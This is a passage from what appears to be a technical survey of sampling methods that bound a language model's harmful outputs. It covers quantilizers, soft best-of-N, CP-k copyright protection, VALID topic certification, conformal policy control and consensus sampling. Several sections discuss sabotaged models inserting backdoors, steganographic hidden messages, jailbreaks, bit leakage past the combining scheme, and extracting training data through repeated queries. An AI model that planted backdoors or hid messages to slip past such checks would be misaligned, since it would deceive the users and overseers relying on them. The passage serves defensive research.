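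A language model can approximate this by drawing M answers and returning one at random from the k with the highest scores. Each draw in the top k has a 1/k chance of being returned, so no answer becomes more than M/k times as likely as it is in a single draw. Best-of-N is the case with k = 1. Choosing from the top 100 of 10,000 has the same limit as best-of-100, a factor of 100. Its answers rank slightly higher on average (at the 99.5th percentile instead of the 99th), but it needs 100 times as many draws.

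Carey also restates Taylor's guarantee for harms that come in degrees. If the reference actions have an average hidden harm of k, meaning harm that the score doesn't measure, the quantilizer's average hidden harm is at most k/q. Taylor proved that this is the best possible guarantee when hidden effects can be arbitrarily harmful but have limited benefits. The guarantee fails if they can also be arbitrarily beneficial, because large hidden benefits among low-scoring actions could offset large hidden harms among high-scoring ones in the reference average, and choosing from the top would keep only the harms. This problem doesn't affect the risk bound, because a probability of harm can't be negative.

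Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games with flawed scores by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring human play. These networks did better by the true measure than agents trained to maximise the flawed score. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of all the human play in only one game, a hopping robot, with q at 1%. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The networks only approximate a quantilizer, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.

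*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. When a chatbot selects among its own answers, the reference distribution is the chatbot's own distribution of answers, so the factor 1/q multiplies the chatbot's existing risk.

The limit also has to apply to complete sequences of actions, because increases in probability multiply across steps. Picking from the top 10% can make an action up to ten times as likely, so an agent that does this at each of six steps can make a particular sequence up to a million times as likely.

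*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimising less strongly reduces performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure. The loss depends on how rare good answers are. If one answer in 1,000 solves a problem, a rule with c = 10 can solve it at most 1% of the time. If half of the answers are good, the same limit reduces performance only a little.

### Gentler ways to favour high scores

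*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing N answers and choosing one at random with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the answer's score and T is a temperature. As T approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-N. At very high temperatures, every answer is about equally likely to be chosen, so the output distribution is close to the original model's.

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer's weight can be more than e^(1/T) times another's. Selection therefore makes an answer at most e^(1/T) times as likely, and never more than N times as likely. With T = 0.5, the limit is 7.4 even for a million candidates. This limit requires scores with a fixed range, because otherwise an answer with an enormous score could be chosen nearly every time.

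Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a reward model that ranked the top 5% in the wrong order. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N at the best temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. Their program needs true rewards for a sample of answers to find that temperature. A developer who wanted to limit harm would have to use safety labels instead.

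Huang and colleagues use weights that rise in a straight line instead of exponentially. Their method, which they call pessimistic, gives an answer with score r a probability of

p(y) × (r − s)/β if r is above s, and zero otherwise.

The user chooses β, and the program sets the cut-off s so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose four equally likely answers have scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and β is 0.3. The cut-off is then 0.3, and the new probabilities are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. Best-of-N with many candidates would return the highest-scoring answer almost every time. A larger β makes the probabilities more equal.

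The program does this by rejection sampling. It estimates the cut-off from one batch of draws, then accepts each answer in a second batch with a probability proportional to its weight. For any fixed β, Huang and colleagues prove that true quality never falls below a fixed limit once N is large enough, though it can still decline as N grows. On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N became less accurate at large N, while the pessimistic method did not. The best β depends on the reward model's error and on how often the original model produces good answers, neither of which the maker usually knows.

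Wachi and colleagues clip the scores to a fixed range of width S, then apply the pessimistic method to answers that have passed a filter. In their simulation, with β = 1, the share of unsafe answers stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. With β = 0.02, it reached 15% at N = 8,192, because the method comes close to picking the highest-scoring answer when β is that small.

In the test with Qwen's answers, the pessimistic method reduced the harm from Beaver's rankings, but with Skywork's rankings it did worse than best-of-N. At N = 256, 8.7% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. Skywork tended to rank safe answers higher, so the pessimistic method lost some safety by following its rankings less closely. A limit on concentration therefore protects against a bad reward model but reduces the benefit of a good one.

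### Why none of this repairs the filter

Let κ be the unsafe share of the answers that pass the filter on a given prompt. If a selection rule chooses only among accepted answers, its risk of returning an unsafe answer is at most κ times the largest factor by which it can raise any answer's probability.

| Selection among accepted answers | Largest factor | Example setting | Limit on the unsafe share if κ is 1% |
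|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1 | None | 1% |
| Pessimistic method | 1 + S/β | S = 1, β = 0.25 | 5% |
| Soft best-of-N, scores from 0 to 1 | e^(1/T) | T = 0.5 | 7.4% |
| Quantilizer | 1/q | q = 10% | 10% |
| Best-of-N | N | N = 100 | 100% |

Wachi and colleagues prove a different limit for the pessimistic method,

κ + √((S/β)·κ(1 − κ)),

which is 21% for the table's settings. Their proof also shows that no answer's weight exceeds 1 + S/β, and this gives the tighter limit of 5%. The formula with the square root comes from a more general theorem, which also covers rules that limit concentration only on average and may raise a few answers' probabilities a great deal.

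None of these rules changes κ. They use only the scores, so they treat an unsafe answer that passed the filter like any other candidate. Even random choice, which adds no concentration, returns unsafe answers at the rate κ. A good reward model can bring the rate below κ, as Skywork did, but only because it gives lower scores to some of the unsafe answers the filter missed. It then acts as a second filter, and the maker has to test it as one.

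*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) ranks candidates by reward minus a multiple of a learned harm score, instead of applying a strict filter. It calibrates the multiple to keep the average harm score within a budget. The penalty can lower the ranking of an answer that a strict filter would barely have accepted. But the method limits only the average of a learned score, so it cannot detect harm that the score misses, and it can still choose an answer with a high harm score if the reward is high enough.

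To promise a true rate of at most 1% with a rule whose largest factor is 5, the maker needs κ to average at most 0.2% over prompts. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 1,500 accepted answers, each to a different prompt and all safe. For best-of-100, the same promise takes 30,000. These figures apply when the system draws its candidates independently. Wachi and colleagues warn that a search that uses earlier scores to steer later drafts may amplify the filter's mistakes more, and their bounds do not cover such a search.

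## Can a trusted model limit what another model says?

A maker can also limit harmful output without judging each answer, by comparing the capable model with a weaker one that the maker trusts. A program draws an answer y from the capable model, p, and computes how likely the trusted reference model, s, would have been to give the same answer. It accepts the answer if

p(y|x) ≤ R × s(y|x)

for some limit R, and otherwise draws again or refuses. A language model can compute the probability of a text it didn't write, so the reference never has to answer anyone and can be much less capable.

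Let Z be the share of draws that the program accepts. Resampling divides the probability of each accepted answer by Z, so the ratio bound holds with c = R/Z. Suppose a medical prompt has only five possible answers and the limit is 100.

| Answer | Capable model | Reference | Ratio | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard advice | 60% | 20% | 3 | Yes |
| Vague but harmless advice | 24.9% | 79.889% | 0.3 | Yes |
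| Unusual advice that is correct | 10% | 0.01% | 1,000 | No |
| Harmful advice | 5% | 0.001% | 5,000 | No |
| A harmful mistake that both models make | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 | Yes |

The program accepts 85% of draws, so c is about 118. The reference gives harmful answers 0.101% of the time, so the bound on the risk is about 12%. That is higher than the capable model's original risk of 5.1%, but the actual risk falls to 0.12% because the main harmful answer has a ratio far above the limit. The bound is much higher than the actual risk because it must also hold when harmful answers have ratios just below the limit.

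### Comparing a model with one that never saw the work

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) applies this comparison to copyright. Under US law, a copyright holder who alleges copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Creating a similar work independently is legal. The natural reference is therefore a model trained without the work.

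They call a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work C in the training data, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as it would be from a model trained without C. It follows that

P(output resembles C) ≤ 2^k × P(output of the model trained without C resembles C).

The probability on the right should be tiny for a long work, because a model that wasn't trained on the work could reproduce it only by chance. An exception is when the prompt contains the work and asks the model to print it, because the reference would then copy it too. Vyas and colleagues think it is reasonable for the definition to permit copying in this case.

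Training a separate reference model for every copyrighted work would take far too much compute. An alternative is to split the training data into two halves and train one model on each. If each work appears in only one half, at least one of the two models has never seen it. If a work may appear in up to m items, splitting the data into m + 1 parts is enough, because at least one part must lack the work.

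Their algorithm, CP-k, then works as follows:

1. Draw an answer from a model trained on all the data.
2. Compute the answer's probability under that model and under both models trained on halves.
3. Accept the answer if the full model makes it at most 2^k times as likely as each of the other two does. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The program doesn't have to identify which half contains a work, because every accepted answer has passed the comparison with both models. The accepted answers satisfy the ratio bound with c = 2^k/Z, where Z is the acceptance rate. Lowering k reduces both 2^k and Z, so the strictest threshold doesn't necessarily give the best bound. If the user sets k so that half of the draws pass, c is only twice 2^k.

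Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They added many copies of two other images, about 2% of the training data in total, and put all the copies of each image in the same half of the data. The full model reproduced both images. With k = 500, CP-k rejected only 3.5% of the model's output, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy.

Even with a factor of 2^500, the bound for an exact copy is below 2^−7000, because they estimate that a model that never saw a particular image would produce it exactly with a probability of about 2^−7680. But infringement also covers images that are merely similar, and the reference model's chance of producing one of those is unknown and much higher. The experiment worked mainly because copies had far higher ratios than other images, so a threshold could separate them.

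For text, they used a related method that combines the two models, each trained on half the data, by giving each token a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities. If each model recites a different memorised work half the time and the two otherwise behave alike, the combined model never recites either work, and every other output becomes twice as likely.

With models of up to 350 million parameters, the combined model predicted text slightly better than either model trained on half the data. For the larger models, k averaged 0.23 per token, or 7% of the average uncertainty about the next token. If k stayed near this average throughout a passage, the chance of copying the passage would shrink exponentially with its length. But the two models probably disagree most on text that only one of them has memorised, so k may be far above average where copying is most likely.

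### How a near access-free model can still copy

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that a model can meet this definition and still reproduce its training data word for word. One proof uses a training method that adds a lookup table to the model. When a prompt describes the ideas of a book in the training data, the model returns the whole book. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so a user could write such a prompt without having read the book.

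Suppose the book is in the first half of the data, and the model trained on that half always returns it. The model trained on the other half would produce the book only by luck, with a probability of, say, 10^−1000. The lower of the two probabilities is then 10^−1000 for the book and zero for every other text. The program rescales these values so that they add up to 1, so the combined model always returns the book.

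This doesn't contradict the theorem, because k can vary between prompts. Here k is about 3,300, so the bound allows a probability of 1. CP-k with a much lower fixed k would reject the book every time and never finish.

Fixing k at a low value for every prompt doesn't solve the problem either, because a user can send many prompts. Suppose the reference answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, so it can't copy anything. With k = 0.1, the protected model may give either answer up to 53.6% of the time. It could store a book as a string of zeros and ones and, when asked about any position, give the correct digit 53.6% of the time. A user who asks about each position 1,000 times and takes the majority answer gets about 99% of the digits right. Cohen proves that, for any k above zero, a user can recover all the training data in this way with a number of queries polynomial in the length of the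 data and 1/k.

Every ratio bound has the same weakness when the harm comes from a combination of answers. If each answer is harmful or harmless by itself, the expected number of harmful answers grows in proportion to the number of queries. But a particular sequence of n answers can be up to c^n times as likely as it is under the reference. At k = 0.1, this factor is about 10^30 for 1,000 queries.

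Both proofs use artificial models, and Cohen grants that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. Cohen also describes some practical evidence against near access-freeness, an attack in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi used repeated queries to make an image model copy a chosen work, although the version of CP-k they attacked differed from the original. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object on legal grounds that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from another source.

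Cohen proposes a definition, called clean-room protection, that covers everything a user does with the model, including sending many prompts. The name comes from the practice of engineers building a compatible product from a description, without seeing the original. Suppose a user would have at most a chance b of copying a protected work if the model had been trained without it. The guarantee then limits the chance that the same user copies a work with the real model.

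Differential privacy can provide such a guarantee. This is a way of training in which adding or removing one item changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. If the training data give access to M copyrighted works, and no work's protected content appears in more than one item, the chance of copying is at most

(e^ε × M + 1) × b.

With ε = 5 and M = 200,000, a user who accepts a 10% risk needs b below about 3 in a billion. Cohen gives a figure of about one in a million for this case, but at that value the formula gives a bound far above 100%. Cohen conjectures that a careful user could achieve a value of b between one in a million and one in a billion, so the guarantee would be useful only if b were near one in a billion.

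No one can check a user's b. Cohen also considers it hopeless to remove all shared content from a collection large enough to train a general model from scratch, but the approach is more practical for fine-tuning an existing model on tens of thousands of carefully checked items.

### A guide model that never sees the prompt

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses a ratio limit to keep a chatbot on its topic. An example of the problem is a health chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud but complies when the user adds a string of odd characters to the request. The paper's method, VALID, uses a small guide model trained only on permitted text, such as answers to medical questions.

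The guide computes the probability of an answer, G(y), without seeing the prompt. The program draws an answer of N tokens from the capable model, L, and releases it if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).

If T draws in a row fail this test, the program refuses. For every prompt x, the probability that the finished system, M, gives the answer y is then

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

This holds because on each draw the capable model produces y with probability L(y|x), and the program releases y only if that probability is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). The program makes at most T draws, so the probability that it releases y is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

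The right-hand side doesn't contain the prompt, so the bound holds for every prompt, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Calibration could not provide this guarantee. The limit of T draws also avoids CP-k's problem with prompts on which almost nothing passes, since the system refuses after T failed draws and the bound stays the same.

An attack on a chatbot usually tries to make a forbidden answer more likely. Under VALID, this works only until the answer's probability reaches a set limit. If the limit is one in a trillion and an attack raises the probability to 90%, the program rejects the answer every time. With one draw, no prompt can make the program give that answer with a probability above one in a trillion.

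The limit grows with length because small differences between the models multiply with each token. Suppose that on one prompt the capable model gives every token of an answer a probability of 10%, while the guide gives each token 5% if the answer is on topic and 1% if it isn't. The ratio is then 2 per token for on-topic answers and 10 per token for off-topic ones. A fixed limit of 1,000 would accept an off-topic answer of three tokens and reject an on-topic answer of ten. An allowance of 4 per token (k = 2) accepts the on-topic answers and rejects the off-topic ones at any length. With one draw, it also limits the probability of a ten-token off-topic answer to about 10^−14 on any prompt, compared with the capable model's 10^−10 on this prompt.

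### What a certificate for a topic covers

VALID's certificate applies to each forbidden answer separately. Emde and colleagues call a system certified at level ε if no single forbidden answer can have a probability above ε on any prompt. They can't list all the forbidden answers, so they check this on a finite test set.

The total probability of all forbidden answers can be much higher than ε, because there are many ways to word instructions for tax fraud. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about one in a billion for a system that answers ten requests a second and can tolerate one answer from the test set per year. That limit is about right for one particular answer, but if the test set contained 1,000 answers, each with a probability at the limit, the system could give about 300 of them a year.

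The tests of VALID used Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical test, the capable model was Llama-3-8B. The guide had 184 million parameters and was trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. Answers to general-knowledge questions served as the off-topic set.

On all three topics, they chose a threshold that wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic answers. At least 95% of the off-topic answers then had probability limits below one in ten billion. Any particular long text is improbable, so it is more informative to compare the limit with the capable model's own probability of giving the same answer to an ordinary prompt. In the medical test, the limit was typically about 24 orders of magnitude lower than that probability.

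Certifying every answer in the medical test's off-topic set was harder, because the answer with the highest limit determines the level. With one draw, a level of one in 100,000 required rejecting 15% of on-topic answers. Allowing five draws roughly halved wrongful rejections at many thresholds and raised the limits only fivefold.

Emde and colleagues also measured how much VALID reduced performance on PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research. They counted a question as correct if Llama chose the right option and VALID accepted the full correct answer.

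| Certified limit for each off-topic test answer | Score on PubMedQA |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| One in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| One in ten billion | 47.7% |

The guide also makes mistakes because it scores answers without seeing the prompt. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns but a terrible one to a question about how often to shower, and a guide for tax advice would give it the same score in both cases. More importantly, an answer can be on topic and still be unsafe. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that their guides probably can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A medical guide may therefore give "this drug is safe in pregnancy" and "this drug is unsafe in pregnancy" similar probabilities. VALID can stop a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud, but it offers little protection against wrong medical advice.

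### Learning the limit from a safe policy's data

Conformal policy control uses labelled data to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. A chatbot's output distribution is one example. Prinster and colleagues assume the safe policy, π₀, has an average loss of at most α. The new policy, π₁, has been optimised for better results, but its average loss is unknown.

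They combine the two by capping the new policy's probabilities. For a ratio limit β, each action a gets a probability proportional to

min(π₁(a|x), β × π₀(a|x)).

If the new policy takes an action 50% of the time, the safe policy takes it 1% of the time and β is 5, the cap lowers the action's probability from 50% to 5% before rescaling. The capped policy matches the safe policy when β is very small and the new policy when β is very large.

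To choose β, the program uses actions that the safe policy has already taken and whose losses are known:

1. Start with the smallest β.
2. Weight each recorded loss by how much more or less likely the capped policy is to take that action than the safe policy was.
3. Add an imaginary case with the worst possible loss and the largest weight that a new case could have.
4. If the weighted average is at most α, try the next larger β. At the first failure, stop and use the last β that passed.

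The labels are essential because the ratio bound alone would be too weak. If the safe policy's risk is close to α, the bound allows a risk above α even when c is only slightly more than 1. The labelled data can show that the actions the new policy favours are harmless.

If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss of the capped policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one case replaces another. With losses between 0 and 1, α at 10% and ε at 2%, the limit is 11.8%. Unlike the theorem for filters, this one doesn't require losses to change smoothly. The loss from an action doesn't depend on β. Only the policy's probabilities do, and the cap makes them change smoothly.

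The theorem assumes exact weights, which are impractical to compute because they involve every possible ordering of the data. Prinster and colleagues therefore approximate the weights and estimate the largest one from samples. The guarantee also holds only on average over situations.

Rescaling the capped probabilities directly would require adding them up over every possible action, which is impossible for text, so the program uses rejection sampling instead. When β is large, it draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability β × π₀/π₁, or always if that number is above 1. When β is small, it draws from the safe policy, which is more efficient in that case, and accepts with probability π₁/(β × π₀), capped at 1. Both procedures produce the same distribution. Unlike CP-k, which discards every output above its limit, this method only makes such actions less likely.

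### Tests of conformal policy control

The test on medical questions used a filter that deletes claims, so it provides no evidence about limits on policy ratios. Prinster and colleagues tested those limits in their other experiments.

In active learning, a program chooses which examples to label next so that its predictions improve quickly. The researchers used three datasets, on robot arm movements, aerofoil noise and health care use. They made unusual examples likely to break a constraint, and a program that seeks out uncertainty tends to choose those examples. With a 20% limit on violations, the controlled program kept violations at the target while its prediction error fell. In some cases, its error was lower than the unrestricted program's.

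The molecule-design experiments used artificial functions that imitate the problem of finding useful biological sequences. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, many of which were infeasible. The safe policy was this model after training on improvements that an earlier search had found. Without control, the infeasible share rose above 80% over repeated rounds of further training, while the calibrated limit kept it lower. Limits somewhat above 60% also gave slightly better final results, probably because the program wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences. A 60% failure rate is tolerable here because a failure wastes only computation, but it would be too high in a medical application where a failure could hurt a patient.

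Another test compared conformal policy control with a standard search program that learns which points to avoid. The task was to find the highest point of a two-dimensional function while avoiding forbidden regions. With a 40% limit on violations, conformal policy control stayed well below the limit. The standard program exceeded it at all three settings tested, and its results were no better overall.

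### Long answers, new answers and unsafe references

Long answers are difficult for all three methods. If the capable model makes each token just 10% more likely than the reference does, the ratio for a 500-token answer is about 5 × 10^20, and a fixed limit would have to be enormous to accept it. VALID avoids this by setting an allowance per token, but the factor in its bound then grows just as fast. With an allowance of 4 per token and one draw, the factor for 100 tokens is about 10^60. To prove that 100-token off-topic answers have a total probability below 1%, the maker would have to show that the guide gives them a total probability below 10^−62, which no feasible amount of sampling could show.

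In conformal policy control, large ratios make the weights very uneven. A few labelled cases can then dominate the average, and the imaginary worst case may carry so much weight that β has to stay close to its minimum. The sequences in the molecule test had only 32 symbols, so the test provides little evidence about policies that write long answers.

A high ratio shows that the reference model is unlikely to give an answer, but not that the answer is harmful. In the table of five answers, the program rejected the unusual but correct advice along with the main harmful answer. With a better reference, the program would reject good advice less often, but a more capable reference is harder to vouch for. Conformal policy control can raise its limit when the data show that the new policy's most likely actions are harmless, but the early data contain few examples of actions the safe policy rarely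 takes. The limit can rise in later rounds as the program collects labels for the capped policies' actions.

None of these methods removes harmful outputs that the reference model is also likely to produce. If a copyrighted work appears in both halves of the training data, both models may memorise it, and CP-k will accept copies. If tax advice gets into a medical guide model's training data, VALID limits such advice less tightly. Conformal policy control needs a reference policy whose average loss is already within the limit. Prinster and colleagues point out that a maker who knows little can choose a loose limit and use any reasonable baseline, but the guarantee is then weaker.

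## Can several models make up for an unsafe one among them?

VALID and conformal policy control need a reference that someone has chosen to trust. Suppose instead that a developer has three capable models and believes that at least two are safe, but doesn't know which two. If each prompt goes to a model picked at random, a third of the answers come from the model that may be unsafe. Kalai and colleagues published a safer way to combine the models, called consensus sampling, in November 2025 and have since revised it. It builds on CP-k, which compares an answer with two models and doesn't require knowing which of them was trained without a given work.

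### Harm that inspection cannot find

Some harms leave no visible trace in the output. A program can do what the user asked and also contain a hidden security flaw, and no procedure can find every such flaw. A picture of a cat can carry a secret message in its pixels (steganography), and finding the message can be provably hard. A filter can't reject these outputs if it can't detect the harm, and nobody can label the examples that calibration would need.

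Generative models offer another kind of evidence because each can compute the probability that it would have produced the picture, whereas a person can't say how likely they would have been to draw exactly that cat. If one model gives the picture a far higher probability than the others do, the picture contains something peculiar to that model. This may be a harmless quirk of style or a hidden message, and consensus sampling is less likely to output the picture in either case.

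### Comparing the lowest probabilities with the average

The user supplies k models, the number s that are assumed to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds, R. For each prompt, the program works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Compute the probability of that answer under every model.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
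4. If the answer fails, return to step 1. After R failures, abstain.

Suppose a prompt asks for a program and has only three possible answers. Models A and B are safe, but someone has sabotaged model C so that it usually adds a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get in. The user sets s to 2.

| Answer | A | B | C | Average of the two lowest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
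| Usual program | 60% | 40% | 10% | 25% | 36.7% | 68% |
| Alternative program | 39.999% | 59.999% | 0% | 20% | 33.3% | 60% |
| Program with a backdoor | 0.001% | 0.001% | 90% | 0.001% | 30% | 0.003% |

A program that picked a model at random and returned its answer would deliver the backdoor 30% of the time. With ten rounds, consensus sampling delivers it about 0.002% of the time and abstains on 0.3% of attempts. It does this without determining which model is sabotaged or what a backdoor looks like.

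### Why the risk stays within R times that of the safest models

The chance of drawing an answer y in any one round is the average of its k probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of accepting y cancels that average and leaves the average of the s lowest probabilities, which is the chance that the round returns y. Over R rounds, the chance of returning y is at most R times that.

The average of the s lowest probabilities can't be higher than the average over any other choice of s models, including the s models with the lowest risk on this prompt. Summing over all y in the unsafe set gives

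risk of consensus sampling ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

This is the ratio bound with c = R. It holds on every prompt and for every unsafe set, whatever the remaining models do. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the unsafe models have no more influence than if the safe models wrote R answers and the unsafe ones could only choose which of these the user receives or make the system abstain.

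The risk bound doesn't require most of the models to be safe. With two models and s = 1, the risk is at most R times that of the safer one. The accepted answers then follow the same distribution as those of the combined text model of Vyas and colleagues, which uses the lower of the two models' probabilities for each answer. But if s is higher than the number of safe models, the bound may be useless. For example, if s is 2 and only one of three models is safe, the average on the right-hand side includes an unsafe model's risk. A lower s is safer but leads to more abstention.

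The proof also holds only if the probabilities are correct. If the operator of model C reported 0% for the backdoor instead of 90%, the program would accept that answer three times out of four. The developer therefore has to run all the models or trust whoever computes the probabilities, and the providers of many commercial models don't reveal them at all.

Multiplying by R makes the bound useless for common failures. Kalai and colleagues give the example of models that attackers can jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training) perhaps 5% of the time. With R = 10, the bound would be 50%. They recommend the method for harms that a safe model would almost never produce by accident, such as a hidden message. The method also suits backdoors better than jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, whereas some jailbreak prompts already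 work on many models.

### How overlap limits abstention

Let Z be the chance that a round ends in acceptance, which is 45% in the example. The system abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. A sabotaged model can lower Z by assigning zero probability to good answers, as model C does with the alternative program, but the damage is limited if the safe models agree.

The overlap of two models on a prompt is

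Δ = Σ min(p_A(y), p_B(y)), summed over all answers y.

The overlap Δ is 1 if A and B have identical distributions and 0 if they never give the same answer. With three models, only C can give an answer a lower probability than both A and B do, so the second-lowest of the three probabilities is at least as high as the lower of A's and B's. The average of the two lowest is then at least half the lower of A's and B's, so Z is at least Δ/2. In the table, A and B overlap by 80%, so Z is at least 40%.

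If the two safe models overlap by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1 and the system abstains with probability at most 0.9^R.

| Rounds (R) | Abstention at most | Risk at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 × the safe models' average |
| 10 | 35% | 10 × |
| 22 | 10% | 22 × |
| 44 | 1% | 44 × |

It takes 44 rounds to bring the abstention rate below 1%, so the upper bound on risk is 44 times the safe models' average risk. To guarantee a risk of at most 1%, the developer would need safe models with an average risk of no more than about 0.02%.

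The general theorem requires a safe majority. It limits the probability of abstaining to (1 − Δ/s)^R, where Δ is the overlap of the k − s + 1 safe models that overlap most. With five models, four of them safe, only two of the four need to overlap well. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule can match this one on both the probability of abstaining and the worst-case ratio of the rule's risk to the safe models' risk.

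The factor of 44 is pessimistic for prompts where the overlap is known. The exact factor by which consensus sampling multiplies the average of the s lowest probabilities is

(1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z,

which is at most 9.9 if Z is at least 0.1 and R is 44. It comes close to 44 only when Z is tiny, and then the system abstains nearly every time. Because the developer can't compute Z for every prompt in advance, 44 is still the number to promise.

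The few answers the system gives on such prompts deserve less trust, because the share that is unsafe can be as high as 1/Z times the safe models' risk, whatever the value of R. If Z is one in 1,000 and R is 44, the system answers about 4% of the time, and an answer may be up to 1,000 times as likely to be unsafe as one from the safe models.

### A test with 30 image prompts

Kalai and colleagues ran two experiments. One used synthetic distributions, so it illustrates the mechanism but can't show how much real models overlap. The other used image generators and 30 prompts, and the system returned no unsafe images. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four.

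The abstention figures are about what the theory predicts. If every prompt had the same Z, an abstention rate of 37% after one round would fall to 0.37^4, or about 2%, after four, which is an average of about half an abstention per 30 prompts.

The safety result is much weaker evidence, and the researchers call the test a sanity check. Thirty outputs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, while the method is meant for far rarer harms. The test also used pictures whose harm a tester can recognise, but the work was motivated by undetectable harms, for which users have to rely on the proof and its assumptions.

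### Overlap on long answers

The most serious practical objection is that two good language models may almost never write the same long text. Vyas and colleagues found an average difference of 0.228 bits per token between their two larger text models, which corresponds to an overlap of about 85% on each token. If these overlaps multiplied, the models would overlap by 21% on a ten-token answer and by about one in seven million on a 100-token answer. At that length, with three models, two of them safe, R would have to be about 67 million for the theorem to guarantee less than 1% abstention.

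Multiplying exaggerates the problem, because one model may give a higher probability to one token and the other model to the next, so the differences partly cancel. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) shows that the KL divergence between two models over a text is the sum of the average divergences at its tokens, so it still grows with the length of the text.

Kalai and colleagues reply that some differences between models may count only once. Two models may tend to use different punctuation, for example, but a good model usually continues the style already used in the text. They also expect more overlap when the form of the answer is tightly constrained, as with a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. For longer answers, they suggest increasing the overlap by having large models write short hints for a small trusted model that produces the final text,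 or by training several models to stay close to the small one.

Another suggestion is to multiply the chance of acceptance by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. This reduces abstention but raises the factor in the risk bound from R to 2^L × R, which is 4,096 when L = 10 and R = 4. The argument for accepting such a large factor is that an attacker who can't see the safe models' probabilities probably can't exploit it fully. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

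### When the models share a fault

A second difficulty is that the models have to overlap in their good answers but not in their faults. If A and B had both learned from the same flawed code, they might both give a vulnerable program a probability of 20%, and consensus sampling would often accept it. The theorem would still hold, because it only limits the risk to a multiple of the safest models' risk, but none of the models would be safe on that prompt.

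Existing models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random guessing. On a second dataset, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and overlapping training data is one likely reason.

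These studies measured ordinary mistakes, so they are strong evidence against relying on consensus for factual accuracy. They are weaker evidence about sabotage, because a backdoor that someone plants in one company's model won't appear in the others unless the attacker can also reach them, for instance through web pages that all the companies use for training.

If three models are each unsafe with a probability of 1%, two or more are unsafe at once only 0.03% of the time when their failures are independent, but 1% of the time when a single cause makes all three unsafe together. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses this kind of calculation for a related guarantee. It combines scores from separate document collections into a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, provided that no more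 than a stated number of collections are hostile. If collections fail at random, the guarantee weakens only by the chance that too many fail at once.

This calculation requires models to fail independently, but models trained on the same data may not. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the chance that several yes-or-no classifiers all fail on the same case. Suppose a rare group makes up a share p of the population. A training set of 1/p examples has about a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, and then every classifier trained on it may misjudge the group. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 4.6 times as much data, and reducing it to one in a million takes about 14 times as much. Extra classifiers don't reduce it, but they can help when errors come from randomness in training. For some learning methods, the chance that all of them fail then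 shrinks exponentially with their number.

### What leaks over many calls

Even when consensus sampling works, the unsafe models can influence which acceptable answer the user gets. They have at most R + 1 options (R answers and abstention), so each call can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret message. With R = 44, this is 5.5 bits, less than one character of ordinary text, but 1,000 calls could leak almost 700 characters.

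The risk of an unsafe answer also accumulates over repeated use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave multi-step interactions, including those of AI agents, to future work.

### Answering instead of abstaining

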